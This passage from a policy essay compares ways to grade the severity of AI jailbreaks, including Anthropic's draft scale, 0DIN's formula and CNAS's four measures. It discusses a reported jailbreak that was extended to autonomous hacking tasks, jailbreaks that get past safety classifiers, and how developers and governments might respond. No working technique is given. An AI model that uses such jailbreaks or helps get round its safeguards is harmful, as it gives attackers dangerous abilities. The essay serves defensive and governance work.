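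CJS avoids part of this problem because it takes account of what attackers can already do and how easily they can get the technique. But it has no axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A developer with 30 days of logs can often check this, and should probably give the result a lot of weight. Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model with access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot.

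The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks with a published formula. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for, and 30% on how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that gets the most dangerous answers on any subject, but only from one of 12 models and one of six developers, would score about 6.5 out of 10. One that works on any subject and all 12 models, but gets answers only a tenth as dangerous, would score 7.3. That ranking may be useful to a company that sells protection for many models, but it could mislead a government that is worried about the most capable one.

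CNAS proposes four measures for the US government:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one area or across several areas.
- **Depth** is whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task.
- **Unlocks** are the abilities it makes available, and how much harm they could do.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

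Depth matters a great deal in hacking but has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale. The UK AI Security Institute's Fable 5 jailbreak became much more serious when the institute extended it from single questions to autonomous tasks. CNAS's measures would show that change clearly, but CJS might split it between breadth and ease of weaponisation. CNAS gives no numbers or formula, so two officials could agree on all four measures and still disagree about a jailbreak's overall severity.

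### What a total can hide

Two very different jailbreaks can get the same total. Here are two invented ones:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known to one research team, hard to use, helps experts with almost any attack | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Posted on a forum, fairly easy to use, helps a little with a few tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

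Adding the scores can be reasonable if they work like earthquake magnitudes. If each point stood for a tenfold increase, adding points would amount to multiplying the quantities behind them, and expected harm depends on the number of uses multiplied by the danger of each. The forum jailbreak would do far less harm per use, but so many more people would use it that the two jailbreaks would be equally serious. This only works if a point represents the same multiple on every axis. Anthropic describes its levels as exponential but gives no evidence that they meet this condition.

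Even if the totals were right, the two jailbreaks would need different responses. The developer should block the forum jailbreak at once, because more people are copying it every hour. The developer has more time to fix the secret one thoroughly, but much more reason to worry about a leak. If somebody posted the secret technique online, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4, and its total from 8 to 12. A low grade that depends on secrecy can become wrong within minutes, so graders should publish or at least record the four scores separately.

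### Who should assign the grade

The scale would have helped Anthropic and the government describe their dispute over Fable 5 more precisely, but probably wouldn't have settled it. Anthropic's tests of weaker models imply a capability gain of zero, which would make the jailbreak informational. An official who thought the same technique would also unlock harder attacks could have given capability gain a 3 or 4. The draft is unclear about whether a grader should score only what a technique has already produced or also what it could produce.

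Someone therefore has to run the experiment, and developers have an interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives developers a reason to grade successful attacks as minor. The two propose that an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would publish how often this happened.

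The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares AI developers who run such a scale to software vendors grading their own flaws, and suggests that an established security organisation such as OWASP take it over. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that they are a founding member of that system, but the argument doesn't depend on this affiliation.

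CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, vary it and test it on models across the industry. Those tests would directly address the disagreement over capability gain. But government graders aren't neutral either, especially if the NSA was pressing for controls on Mythos before anyone reported a jailbreak. Ideally, at least one grader would neither sell the model nor decide whether to restrict it. When graders disagree, they should identify the axis they disagree about and the test that would settle it.

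Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that a wider industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic didn't name among its partners in June. Anthropic published its own scale in July as an early draft and doesn't seem to have revised it since. There seems to be no public record yet of a government and a developer using either system to decide how to respond to a real jailbreak.

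### Matching the response to the danger

A severity grade doesn't determine a response by itself. The developer also needs to know how long a patch will take and whether it can restrict the dangerous ability without withdrawing the whole model. CNAS doesn't set thresholds between its possible responses, which range from a patch to cutting off public access. One reasonable way to do so would be:

| What the jailbreak provides | Repair | Access until the repair works |
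|---|---|---|
| Only what weaker models already give | Routine patch, or none if it would block too much legitimate work | Unchanged |
| A narrow but real advantage, reported privately | Emergency patch | Unchanged, with closer monitoring |
| A broad advantage that will take days or weeks to block | New classifier or redesigned safeguards | Vetted users only for the affected ability |
| A severe advantage that attackers are already using and the developer can't isolate | Same, checked by outside testers | Model offline |

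The third row is difficult to put into practice. A developer normally restricts one ability by having classifiers block requests for it, but a serious jailbreak may get past those classifiers. Making them stricter helps only if the jailbreak doesn't beat the stricter version too. Identity checks can instead keep people from using the model before they type anything. But if the developer can't keep unvetted users away from the one ability, it has to vet everyone who uses the model or take the model offline.

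Anthropic has made firm promises only about the most severe jailbreaks. Once it confirms that a jailbreak is this severe, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, which is very late to start. A team will also monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The company has set no deadlines for lower severity levels and hasn't committed to taking a model offline at any level.

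Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. If officials had received Amazon's finding this way in June, along with the results of tests on weaker models, they would at least have had Anthropic's evidence before deciding.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA meet with developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Officials could then judge a new jailbreak against recent experience instead of learning the basics during an emergency. CNAS also points out that governments can reduce the harm from a jailbreak without changing the model, by helping likely targets strengthen their systems. This may be the only response that helps much when a hacking jailbreak also works on open-weight models.

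### What the law allows

The testing scheme in the US executive order of 2 June is voluntary. Section 2(d) also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information on software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has agreed to take part in the clearinghouse and to give designated agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards, but none of these measures lets the government keep an unsafe model off the market.

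The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 using export controls, which depend on users' location and nationality, but a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied with the order while leaving the model available to every American with its safeguards unchanged. Anthropic wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

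The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more direct powers. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks, and can demand access to it through an interface or other technical means. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

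These powers fit the problem better than export controls, because they concern the danger of the model and not the nationality of its users. But they are probably too slow for a jailbreak that is spreading online, since the Commission has to gather evidence and may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by harm that has already occurred. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it probably doesn't count, so European officials could still first hear of one from the news.
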